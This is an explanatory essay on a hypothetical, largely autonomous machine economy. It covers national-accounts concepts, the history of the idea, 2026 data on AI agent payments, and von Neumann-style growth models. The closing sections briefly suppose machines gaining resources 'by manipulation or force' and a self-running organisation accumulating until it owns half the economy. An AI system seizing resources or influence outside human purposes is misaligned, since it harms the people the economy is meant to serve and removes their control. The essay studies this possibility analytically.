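# A largely autonomous machine economy growing alongside a slower human economy

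## The scenario and the economics needed to follow it

The machine economy is a hypothetical part of the world economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work and trade mostly with one another. Automated mines sell metal to automated factories, the factories sell robots and chips to data centres and the mines, and firms run by software sell designs to all of them. The human economy is all production that relies on human labour, together with all spending by people and their governments. People still farm, teach, nurse and shop, but little of what either economy produces goes to the other. The machine economy's output doubles every year or two, or faster, while the human economy's output grows by a few per cent a year.

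The scenario combines three claims: machines produce with very little labour, they trade mostly among themselves, and their output doubles much faster than the human economy's. Any of these can be true without the others. A factory with no workers that makes televisions for households fits the first claim but not the second. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses the programs in share markets that already trade with each other in fractions of a second, but fast trading doesn't mean that output is growing fast.

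Today's AI sector is growing quickly, but it is not separate from the human economy. It sells mainly to people and to firms that people run, and it depends on them for chips, electricity and staff. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent in each of 2024 and 2025. Their accounts treat most AI services as exports to the human economy, and chips, power and labour as imports from it. They chose this treatment without surveying who bought what. The output that stays inside the sector is mostly the training of new models. They assign about half of all AI computing to training, but acknowledge that the evidence for this split is anecdotal.

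### Measuring an economy

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, uses the example of a kayak maker, which can introduce most of the accounting. In this example, with invented figures, the maker sells 100 boats a year at $1,000 each, for $100,000, and spends $60,000 on fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. These are intermediate inputs, which a producer buys from others and uses up. The remaining $40,000 is the maker's value added, which is its output minus its intermediate inputs. Out of that, the maker pays $25,000 to an employee and $3,000 in taxes, and keeps $12,000 as profit.

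Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value added within a territory in a period. It includes the kayak maker's $40,000 and the value added by the fibreglass maker, the power station and every other producer there. Summing sales instead would count the fibreglass twice, once when its maker sold it and again in the price of the kayak. Value added includes both wages and profit, so a workshop of robots that kept as profit what the kayak maker pays its employee would add just as much to GDP.

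The United Nations' *Introduction* to the draft 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for national economic statistics, lists three uses for whatever an economy produces and does not use up as an input: consumption, investment (which accountants call capital formation) and export. The category depends on how the buyer uses the product. A family that buys a kayak to paddle at weekends consumes it, while a rental company that buys an identical kayak to hire out for ten summers invests, because the kayak will help it produce for years. Similarly, electricity that lights a living room is consumption, but electricity that runs a factory robot is an intermediate input, however independent the robot. Under these rules, an economy with no people and no government consumes nothing, so everything it produces beyond its inputs and exports is investment.

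The rulebook also has only two kinds of economic actor: households, and legal entities such as companies and governments. Both can own assets and owe debts in their own right. An AI agent that orders computing time is neither, so statisticians record the purchase under the firm behind the agent. Trade between machines therefore appears in the accounts as trade between companies.

Gross national income, or GNI, counts the income of a country's residents, both people and firms, wherever it is earned. It equals GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income that goes abroad. If the kayak maker's owner lives in another country and draws the whole profit, that $12,000 counts toward the GDP of the workshop's country and the GNI of the owner's country. A cluster of automated factories could raise one country's GDP and another's GNI in the same way. Both measures are gross, meaning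 that they don't subtract the value equipment loses through wear. If the maker's moulds lose $5,000 of their value in a year, its net contribution is $35,000. The gap between gross and net would be much wider in an economy full of machines with short working lives.

Nominal growth is growth in money values, while real growth excludes changes in price. If the kayak maker sold 100 boats at $1,000 each this year and sells 150 at $600 each next year, its nominal sales fall from $100,000 to $90,000, but its real output rises by half. In an economy with thousands of products, measured real growth depends on whose purchases the statistician tracks. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, pointed out that the goods machines use become cheaper faster than the goods people use, so real growth over the same years is faster when measured by the goods machines use.

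Doubling time is how long an economy takes to double its output. At a growth rate *g* per year, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which gives 35 years at 2 per cent and one year at 100 per cent. Differences in growth rate this large eventually outweigh differences in starting size. If a machine economy begins at a hundredth of the size of the human economy and doubles every year, while the human economy grows at 2 per cent, the machine economy becomes the larger in just under seven years. Halfway through that time, it is still a tenth of the human economy's size.

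The interest rate is the price of having resources now instead of later. Someone who lends $1,000 at 5 per cent gets $1,050 back after a year. Fast growth tends to raise the interest rate. If $1,000 buys a robot that can build a copy of itself within the year at little extra cost, and the price of robots doesn't fall, the owner ends the year with $2,000 worth of robots. Nobody who could buy such a robot would lend at 5 per cent. The return would be smaller if robots became cheaper, which might well happen as they are copied in large numbers.

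### How the idea developed

The scenario took shape as writers removed people from the economy one role at a time. The economist W. Brian Arthur started with clerks in his essay *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, October 2011). The essay describes the three or four seconds after a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in machine. Computers look up the flight's status and the traveller's history, seat choice, lounge access and security record, and begin to adjust the passenger count to balance the aircraft's weight. Twenty years earlier, a person at a counter checked travellers in. People with clipboards also used to register each freight arrival at Rotterdam and telephone ahead to the next destination. Now a gateway reads the shipment's radio tags and exchanges data with the shipper, the depots and the stops along the route.

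Arthur called the sum of such processes a second economy and described it as "vast, silent, connected, unseen, and autonomous". He used "autonomous" to mean only that people do not take part in running the system, though they may design it. He made a rough estimate that the digital economy would match the physical one in size about two decades after the essay, around 2031. The estimate is hard to test because national accounts do not measure such processes separately.

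Arthur's second economy is also much more closely tied to the human economy than the machine economy would be. By Arthur's own account, it made nothing tangible. It billed customers, navigated aircraft and helped to diagnose patients, and it responded to physical events, such as a truck passing a sensor. In the terms above, most of it was an intermediate input to the human economy. Arthur did foresee the trouble with jobs, arguing that business-process work was disappearing into the second economy and would not come back. Because the West had long distributed its wealth through jobs, the main problem would shift from producing prosperity to distributing it. A 2017 follow-up, which Arthur quotes on the web page *The Autonomous Economy*, added that intelligence had moved out of workers' brains and into the exchange among algorithms.

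Robin Hanson, another economist, had by then already described an economy in which machines replace human workers. *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, identified human time and attention as the economy's one permanent shortage. Hanson expected that machines that relieved it, most likely software emulations of human brains, would make growth jump, perhaps to the point where the economy doubled every week to a month. Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes the society that such emulations would form, with ordinary people living comfortably on its margins. Because the emulations earn wages, buy things and show off as humans do, Hanson's economy never lacks customers.

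Scott Alexander took the customers out. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay of 2016 on the blog Slate Star Codex, keeps Hanson's fast growth and drops the humanlike minds. It imagines algorithms that manage, finance and staff firms whose only buyers are other such firms, in the simplest case a closed loop of steel and mining robots. Alexander was not convinced that this would happen. Companies come into being to meet some human demand, directly or through layers of other companies, and their chains of ownership should lead back to human shareholders in the end, so a closed loop would have to form by accident. (Alexander put a question mark after the point about shareholders.)

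Korinek's 2018 work turned an idea previously discussed in essays into a formal economic model. In the model, humans and machines are the same kind of entity. Both supply work and use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, and an economy made up only of machines is feasible.

The subject became less speculative once companies began to sell AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, contributed the concept of permeability, the degree to which events in an economy of agents affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect present trends to produce a highly permeable agent economy, nearly the opposite of this scenario, and they think sealing it off would take coordination that no single actor can supply. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the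 economist Andrew Koh point out that contracts and courts rely on each party having a registered identity and someone to hold liable, and that no such system exists for agents.

Several works from 2026 addressed narrower parts of the problem. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce and exchange resources without being told to behave economically, although researchers had built scarcity into their environment. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models when humans and AI agents would buy from each other, and in some outcomes the more powerful agents do not benefit the less capable ones. Korinek and McKelvey proposed AI GDP, a measure of AI's value added that treats all AI activity as if it happened on a separate island. Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*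 (2026) removes the last human role, that of the saver. It works out when saving from machine income alone could pay for further automation, a condition it calls automation breakaway.

### What is at stake

Most people receive their share of economic growth through wages. If a machine economy doubles every year but hires nobody, people outside it gain only if they own part of it, sell it something, or receive transfers from a government that taxes it. They could also become poorer. In a 2018 analysis, Korinek attributes this danger to resources in fixed supply, such as land, for which people would have to compete with ever more machines.

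Hanson was more optimistic. He expected the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy, and even a small part of that wealth should be enough to live on comfortably. This conflicts with Korinek's view less than it seems to, because Hanson agreed that most humans could not live on their wages if machines took over every task. The people he expected to be comfortable own something or receive part of what others own, while Korinek is concerned about those who have only their labour to sell.

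Official statistics spread AI activity across cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and dozens of other industry categories, so governments cannot use them to tell how large it is. Rich countries rely heavily on income and payroll taxes, and machines earn no wages to tax. Korinek and McKelvey argue that a finance ministry projecting its revenue ten years ahead from conventional data would badly underestimate the chance of suddenly losing that tax base. The ministry also could not estimate from official figures how much a replacement tax on computing or AI services would raise. Central banks use the same data to judge how fast an economy can grow and what interest rate suits it.

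New economic accounts take a long time to build. Statisticians took decades to start counting research spending as investment after this was first proposed. A machine economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in one decade.

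## What it would mean for the two economies to be separate

Four links can connect the machine economy to the human economy. Machine firms may buy inputs from people, sell output to them, belong to them, and use their money and credit. The two economies would be completely separate if none of these links remained. Partial separation is a matter of degree, and one link can weaken while the others stay strong.

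A robot-run chip factory depends on the human economy for inputs if it buys electricity from a utility with human staff or rents its site from a human landlord. This dependence ends only when other machine firms supply everything the factory uses, from ore to repairs. A machine firm can also depend on human buyers, directly or indirectly. If it sells steel only to other machine firms, it still serves people when the steel goes into cars that people use.

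People can still own machine firms that they no longer trade with. A pension fund could hold every share in a group of machine firms that neither buy from people nor sell to them, and its members would grow richer each year, at least on paper. Money and credit can also connect the two economies. Machine firms that keep their accounts in dollars and borrow from ordinary banks are exposed to every change in interest rates that a central bank makes for the human economy. They would be much less exposed if they paid each other in their own currency and bought new machines out of profit.

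Isolation means little exchange, and autonomy means needing no human labour. Either can occur without the other. A factory without workers is autonomous, but it isn't isolated if it makes televisions for households. A remote village that feeds and clothes itself is isolated, even though it runs almost entirely on human labour.

### A two-economy example

An example with invented numbers makes the links easier to compare. The human economy has value added of 100 in a year, and the machine firms' combined accounts for that year are as follows.

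| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Intermediate inputs sold to other machine firms | 60 |
| New machines installed | 19 |
| Sales to humans | 2 |
| **Total output** | **81** |
| Inputs bought from other machine firms | −60 |
| Inputs bought from humans | −1 |
| **Value added** | **20** |

The 60 that machine firms sell to each other counts as both a sale and a purchase, so it cancels out. The value added of 20 is the 19 of new machines plus the 2 sold to humans, minus the 1 bought from humans.

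Trade between the two economies totals 3, which is 15 per cent of the machine economy's value added but only 3 per cent of the human economy's. The first percentage can fall without any drop in trade. If the machine economy doubles from 20 to 40 and trade stays at 3, the share drops to 7.5 per cent.

The 60 in sales between machine firms is a poor guide to the machine economy's size. If all the machine firms merged, those sales would become deliveries within a single company and would no longer be counted as sales, but value added would still be 20. Payments between machines can therefore be large even when production is small.

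The machine firms pay no wages in this example, so the whole 20 is profit. They pay 1 of it to human shareholders as dividends and spend the other 19 on the new machines.

People who buy 2 from machine firms need some way to pay for it. Payments from one person to another don't help, because they only move money around inside the human economy. For people as a group, the means of payment must come from the machine economy, or from running down what they own or adding to what they owe. The external account, which records all payments between the two economies, must therefore satisfy this identity:

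*human purchases from machines = human sales to machines + dividends + taxes and transfers + borrowing and asset sales*

In the example, 2 = 1 + 1 + 0 + 0. The dividend term includes interest that machine firms pay to people, and the asset-sale term includes spending from savings. The last term is net, so it is negative in a year when people lend to machine firms or buy newly issued shares from them. The identity holds by construction. It limits which combinations are possible but doesn't show which term causes another to change.

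Suppose people own no shares in the machine firms, collect no tax from them, borrow nothing and sell no assets. Their purchases then fall from 2 to 1, the amount they earn from their own sales. The machine firms keep the extra 1 and, if their total output doesn't change, install new machines worth 20 instead of 19. Their value added is still 20, so no one could tell from that figure that people had lost half their purchases. If the machine firms then switched to a machine supplier for the 1 they buy from people, people's purchases would fall to zero.

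Selling assets postpones this constraint. If people sell land worth 1 to the machine firms, on top of their sales and dividends in the original example, they can buy 3 that year. But they can sell each plot only once, and the new owners collect the rent afterwards. A separate machine currency wouldn't remove the constraint either, since people would still have to earn it, borrow it, receive it as dividends or tax, or sell assets for it.

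### Permeability and separate currencies

One economy can affect the other through asset prices as well as trade. Suppose investors value the machine firms in the example at 40, and people own all the shares. If the share price halves, people lose 20, which is ten times what they buy from machine firms in a year. Permeability, as Tomašev and colleagues define it, includes such effects, so an economy that exchanges few goods with people can still be highly permeable.

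"Virtual Agent Economies" uses the term "sandbox economy" for any set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. It classifies these economies by origin and by permeability, meaning how freely they interact with the human economy. A sandbox economy may emerge unplanned as people adopt agents, or somebody may build it intentionally, for instance to test agents safely. An unplanned, fully permeable sandbox economy amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

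At the other extreme, *Diagon* (2026) describes a closed experiment, a simulated labour market whose agents cannot carry out their own assigned tasks and so must invite bids from other agents. At regular intervals the market deactivates the poorest agent and copies the richest. Even here, each agent gets its tasks from a principal, the party on whose behalf it acts.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly assuming a permeable economy will emerge by default, but their scenarios make this plausible because each agent acts for someone who already takes part in the human economy. In one scenario, two people's AI assistants bid against each other for the same holiday accommodation. In another, research agents pay to use other organisations' data and instruments.

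Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a related point about demand. People generally use an agent to shop for a gas grill because they want a good grill at a good price, not because they enjoy watching it compile a price list. As long as this is why agents trade, their purchases will mostly lead back to purchases by people or their firms.

A separate currency could make the boundary less permeable. Agents would pay one another in special tokens, and people could exchange these for ordinary money only under certain rules, perhaps with human oversight. A crash in the agents' markets might then do less damage outside them. But agents also have to deal with people and traditional businesses, so the tokens would need to be convertible. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

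That judgement about usefulness to people is a good reason why nobody would set out to build a sealed economy, except perhaps as an experiment. It doesn't rule out an economy that starts by serving people and continues after its links to them have weakened, because its firms can supply one another. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some impermeability might arise naturally if humans and AIs find it hard to do business together.

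### Three hard cases

High-frequency trading, in which algorithms trade shares too fast for any person to intervene, is highly autonomous, but its boundary with the human economy is very permeable. People own the trading firms, the trades are in ordinary currencies, and the shares are claims on companies that mostly serve the human economy. Most of the turnover also isn't production. When one algorithm sells a $100 share to another, an existing asset changes hands, and only the trading services around the sale count as output. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse often attributed to trading algorithms, as a warning of how trouble could spread from an agent economy.

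A data centre that buys power and sells answers needs few staff, but it has human suppliers and customers. Suppose it builds its own solar plant and starts selling only to a robot factory. Its own books would then show no trade with humans, but whether those links have really gone depends on what the robot factory makes and who buys it. In the two-economy example, the machine firms' final products are 19 of new machines and 2 of sales to humans. If all of these use inputs in the same proportion, 2/21 of the 60, or almost a tenth, goes into products for people. The true share could be higher, because some of the new machines may also make things for people in later years.

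The data centre also shows that the amount of trade between the two economies depends on where one draws the boundary. If the centre's electricity supplier replaces all its workers with robots, the supplier joins the machine economy. The centre's electricity then counts as a purchase from machines instead of humans, even though the supply itself hasn't changed.

The clearest case of separation would be a factory on the Moon that mines its own materials, builds copies of itself and ships nothing home. After the first launches it would have no human suppliers or customers, and it might have no use for money. A company on Earth could still hold the legal title. Its shareholders could make fortunes by selling their shares to other people, but no payment would cross between the two economies, so every line of the external account would be zero. The title is valuable only if the company can one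 day make the factory send back goods or money, and otherwise the company owns the factory only in law.

### What AI agents buy and sell in 2026

Researchers have built several small markets for agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated one created by Microsoft researchers. Some agents act for customers who want, say, a Mexican meal with free parking, and others act for the restaurants. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked perfectly. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as good quality did.

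In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargain for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. The models made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand them over. Agents did all the trading, but people owned the goods before and after. The closest thing to an exception was a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which one employee's agent chose for $3 after she told it to buy itself a gift. The balls are now in Anthropic's office.

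The most visible evidence beyond experiments comes from x402, a payment method that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program asks a server for something, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer pegs to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then posts the payment to a public blockchain and covers the network fee. A developer puts money in the program's wallet beforehand but doesn't approve each purchase.

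Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for these payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The cumulative total rose from about 1,500 payments by mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later. More than 87 per cent of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The agents bought computing power, live web data and software tools. They could, for example, pay a more capable AI model for help or pay to have code checked for security flaws. Purchases like these are intermediate inputs, like the 60 in the two-economy example.

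But most of the payments on Base weren't purchases from an independent seller. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on the network, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026, and traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went next. About 21 per cent of the payments, accounting for 54 per cent of the value, were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent of the payments were between wallets in the same linked group, and only 15 per cent went to wallets outside the payer's group.

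Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. Another operator's wallets made 31.6 million payments into a single account, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the wallet that had funded the paying wallets. Operators have a reason to inflate the number of completed payments because public rankings of x402 services count them, and facilitators were paying the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled only about $356,000.

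They could not establish how much of the remainder was real trade. They could show only about $188,000 going from unlinked wallets to services in the main public catalogue. Their upper limit is $20.3 million, which includes everything they could not prove to be fictitious. That limit is generous because it counts all payments within linked groups, in case some came from real customers of a platform that manages their wallets.

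In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the analytics company TRM Labs tried to separate AI agents' spending from that of ordinary scripts. Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Payers that behaved like agents, making small payments of varying size, accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of this, or roughly $0.15 million to $1.9 million. The test may miss agents that repeatedly use one service at a fixed price, since ordinary scripts do the same.

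Estimates from companies that sell or invest in payment technology are also modest once they exclude circular transfers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, using data from the research firm Artemis, puts x402's total at $15.0 million up to April 2026. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cuts a reported 30-day total of $24 million to $3 million on the blockchain, and then to $1.6 million after excluding circular trades.

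Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reaches a much larger total by counting every payment on five blockchains in August 2026 that used the same kind of signed authorisation, whatever it was for. One contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the money. Two repeating patterns made up 83 per cent of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. In one, a single wallet paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others.

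Speculation inflated the totals too. According to Hodge, much of the x402 spending in late 2025 was consistent with people creating meme tokens, novelty cryptocurrencies that buyers hope to resell at a higher price. These tokens aren't used to produce anything. Spending on a single AI-analysis service also surged in late 2025. When spending on AI services returned in mid-2026, it came through a payment router for agents instead.

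Some real commerce remains. Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that took ten or more payments in July 2026, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August. The median seller took in only $2.50 that month. One seller, described by a16z crypto, supplies sales leads to other companies' AI agents, and so helps human sales teams find customers.

In an economy of machines supplying machines, money would pass along chains, as in the two-economy example, where a robot maker pays a steelmaker and the steelmaker pays a mine. Ling and colleagues found almost no such chains on Base. Each cluster of wallets mostly pays one central account, and different central accounts share hardly any customers. A legitimate business that charges many customers for small services would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the payments are fake. The data also leave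 out whatever agents buy by card, by invoice or through their developers' cloud accounts, which could be far more.

There is less evidence of machines buying from people. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents could hire humans for tasks, including physical ones, attracted attention in 2026. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 paid tasks advertised in May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The sites' data labelled the customer as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and the labels can't show whether a person was directing the agent. More than half of the 779 tasks had already been cancelled.

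Agents don't have a separate currency either. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of x402 spending was in USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. Mastercard launched its own service for payments between agents in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

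## Whether production can go on without human buyers or savers

A familiar objection to the scenario is that full automation would destroy its own market. Firms keep producing only if they can sell what they make, and their final customers are people, whose incomes come mostly from work. If automation takes away that work, people lose the incomes they need to buy what firms make, and firms eventually have no reason to produce.

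Final customers don't have to be people, because a firm that invests in a robot is also a final customer. In the two-economy example, machine firms could lose all their trade with people and still have value added of 20, made up entirely of new machines, as long as total output held up. People can also buy things without working if they live on dividends or transfers.

The objection is partly right. Producing goods worth 20 always generates income of 20, but nobody has to spend it. Suppose the machine firms sold nothing to people and bought new machines worth only 12. Machines worth the other 8 would go unsold, and their makers would cut production and order less steel. An economy without human buyers therefore needs firms that keep investing nearly everything they earn.

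### Ghost GDP

The best-known recent version of the objection is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional financial memo dated June 2028, which CitriniResearch presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI agents replace white-collar workers, who then spend less. Companies that sell to consumers respond to weaker sales by cutting more staff and buying more AI. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 per cent, share prices are 38 per cent below their peak, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. For example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys no consumer goods.

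A typical company in the scenario used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million that employees lost, half went to AI suppliers and the company saved the other half, which it can keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower prices. Total spending falls only if whoever receives the money holds on to it. In CitriniResearch's own account, much of it is spent, because companies put record profits straight back into AI computing and the largest data-centre owners invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter. So this output does circulate, but among firms instead of through households.

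Competition and government payments are other reasons to doubt the spiral. If several suppliers sell AI that can do a job, competition should push its price far below the old wage, and much of the saving should reach customers as lower prices. If spending falls while production rises, a government can also send people money with little risk of inflation, since there are more goods to buy. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the whole argument to ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals.

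That seems too dismissive, because a deep recession could still happen along the way. Laid-off workers may cut their spending long before new factories and data centres can make up for the lost demand, and governments may be slow to act. Debts also stay fixed when incomes fall. The scenario cites $13 trillion of US mortgages, which lenders granted assuming that borrowers would keep earning about as much as before.

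Growth models can't settle whether production can go on without human buyers or savers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its model keeps output at its potential, so job losses cannot cause a recession through weak demand. The other models in this section have the same limitation. They can show whether a machine economy could keep running at full capacity, but not whether the economy would reach that point without a crash.

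### Steel and robots

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex describes a minimal machine economy of two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or for the other's product, if that is cheap enough. The two could supply each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander didn't know whether anything as complicated as a real economy could form such a loop, but noted that one loop would be enough.

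The mathematics of such loops is much older than the essay. John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1971), first published in German in 1937, describes an economy in which goods are made mainly from one another. Production can be circular, with one good helping to make a second, which helps to make the first. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. It has only processes, each with its inputs and outputs. Workers use up food and other necessities in the model much as a furnace uses up coal. Von Neumann wanted to know which processes such an economy would use, how fast it could grow, and what prices and interest rate would go with that growth.

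Suppose making a unit of steel uses up a quarter of a robot, making a robot uses up one unit of steel, and each process takes a year. An economy that starts with 100 robots and 200 units of steel can use all the robots to make 400 units of steel and all the steel to make 200 robots. After a year both stocks have doubled, and they can double again the next year.

An economy with *r* robots and *s* units of steel this year will have *s* robots and 4*r* units of steel next year. Both stocks grow by the same factor *g* only if *s* = *gr* and 4*r* = *gs*. These equations give *g*² = 4, so *g* = 2, and the economy must hold two units of steel for every robot. Other starting proportions give uneven growth at the same average pace. If there are 100 of each at the start, steel quadruples in the first year and robots quadruple in the second.

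Prices have to fit too. If steel costs $1,000 a unit and a robot costs $2,000, the steelmaker turns $500 worth of robot into $1,000 worth of steel, and the robot maker turns $1,000 worth of steel into a $2,000 robot. Each doubles its money in a year, so the interest rate is 100 per cent, the same as the growth rate. Nobody earns a wage and no household buys anything, but every unit of output has a buyer because the next year's production needs it. (The yearly doubling comes from the invented inputs and says nothing about how fast real machines could multiply.)

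If a third company in this economy learned to make televisions out of steel, it would go out of business unless people had money from some source to buy them. Neither of the other processes uses televisions, so no one else would pay for them.

People might have money because they own the companies. The web page *Von Neumann System* describes how the economist Michio Morishima added consumption to the model in 1960. In his version, workers spend all their wages, capitalists spend a fixed share of their profits, and firms buy inputs for the next round. Without workers, only the capitalists' spending and the firms' purchases remain. In the steel-and-robot example, half of each year's output replaces what production used up, and the rest is profit. If the owners consume a fifth of their profit, people take a tenth of all output, and the growth factor drops from 2 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

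| Share of output people take | Yearly growth factor | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 357 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Contrary to the demand objection, human customers slow the machine economy's growth when it is at full capacity, because whatever they take can't be used to make more machines. People may gain by taking a smaller share. If they take a tenth of output each year instead of a quarter, they get less at first but more from the seventh year on, because the economy grows faster.

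Human suppliers can hold the machine economy back much more than human customers can. Suppose every new robot needs an inspection that only a person can do, and that people can inspect 1,000 robots in the first year and 3 per cent more each year after that. The economy makes 200 robots in the first year, then 400, then 800. In the fourth year it could make 1,600, but the inspectors can pass only 1,093. From then on, the number of new robots grows by 3 per cent a year.

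To grow that slowly, the economy needs to reinvest only 51.5 per cent of its output, if it keeps steel and robots in the same proportions. The other 48.5 per cent has no use within the loop. The inspectors could charge a great deal for their time, since nothing else is scarce. Machine firms would have a strong incentive to economise on inspections, but to keep doubling they would have to cut inspection time per robot by 48.5 per cent every year.

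*We Won't be Missed* calls work of this kind bottleneck work, meaning that it is essential for unhindered growth, and calls other work supplementary. It assumes that AI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work by computing. Under that assumption, the economy automates every bottleneck as computing power expands. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, even if some supplementary work remains exclusively human. If that assumption failed and even one bottleneck stayed human for good, the 3 per cent case would apply instead.

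Von Neumann assumed that natural resources could expand without limit. Korinek's model of humans and machines includes something that can't be reproduced, such as land or energy. It has a single production equation:

*Y = F(humans' work, machines' work, T) = X*ₕ *+ X*ₘ

Here *T* is the fixed resource, and output *Y* divides into what humans absorb, *X*ₕ, and what machines absorb, *X*ₘ. Economists conventionally call the first consumption and the second investment, but Korinek treats them alike. He calls the possible steady combinations of human and machine numbers the absorption frontier. More machines mean fewer humans when machines are not very productive, but more productive machines can support a larger human population than could live without them.

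A machine-only economy is the end of that frontier where there are no humans. It is feasible if machines working alone on the fixed resource can produce at least enough for their own upkeep, and impossible if some human work is essential. Because the resource is fixed, the machine population eventually levels off. Where an economy ends up on the frontier depends on who controls resources. Machines might gain them through the market, by being more productive or more patient savers, or outside it, by manipulation or force. Korinek added that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness. This shows that an economy without people is possible, but not that firms founded to serve people would ever turn into one.

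### Whether firms would close the loop

Alexander thought production probably would not go on without human buyers or savers, because companies arise to serve human demand, directly or through other companies, and people should remain the "stockholders of last resort". Nobody wants a closed loop of steel and robots for its own sake, so nobody should pay to create one.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) offers some support. It describes purchases as votes that steer a fully automated economy towards what people want, and suggests that these votes would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. But it starts from a theorem by Kantorovich that explicitly assumes production aims to maximise consumption, valued at market prices. Prices can coordinate production very well given that aim, but the dispute is about whether firms would keep it.

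Alexander's chain from companies back to people could break in several ways, the first of which is by accident. Slate Star Codex mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other, with no person watching, until the price of a book on fly genetics rose above $20 million. That loop cost almost nothing to run. A loop of factories is less likely to arise by accident because it uses up ore and energy, so every firm in it has to cover its costs. Once such a loop existed, though, people could keep it going deliberately, because any investor would want to put money into it at the returns in the steel-and-robot example.

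A second possibility is that production drifts away from human purposes. Alexander imagines a maker of electric-car batteries whose product lets a parent drive a child to football. Machines replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, and later the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mine from any human customer, and each supplier's goal differs slightly from what the next one needs, the mine may end up serving nobody. If each layer lost 1 per cent of the purpose that reached it, 37 per cent of the original would be left after a hundred. This arithmetic is too pessimistic for an ordinary supply chain, where a supplier whose goods don't suit the buyer loses the sale. Drift is much more plausible where the last buyer is also a machine firm and no person judges the result.

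Somebody could also give a machine-run organisation a purpose of its own. Alexander's example is a rich philanthropist who founds a self-running charity to support mathematical research. He reasoned that if the charity held 0.1 per cent of the money, it would have only 0.1 per cent of the influence on what the economy makes.

That holds only while its share stays constant. Suppose the charity postponed its research and reinvested everything, so that its wealth doubled each year, while everyone else consumed a tenth of their output, so that their wealth grew by a factor of 1.8 each year. The charity would own half the economy after about 66 years.

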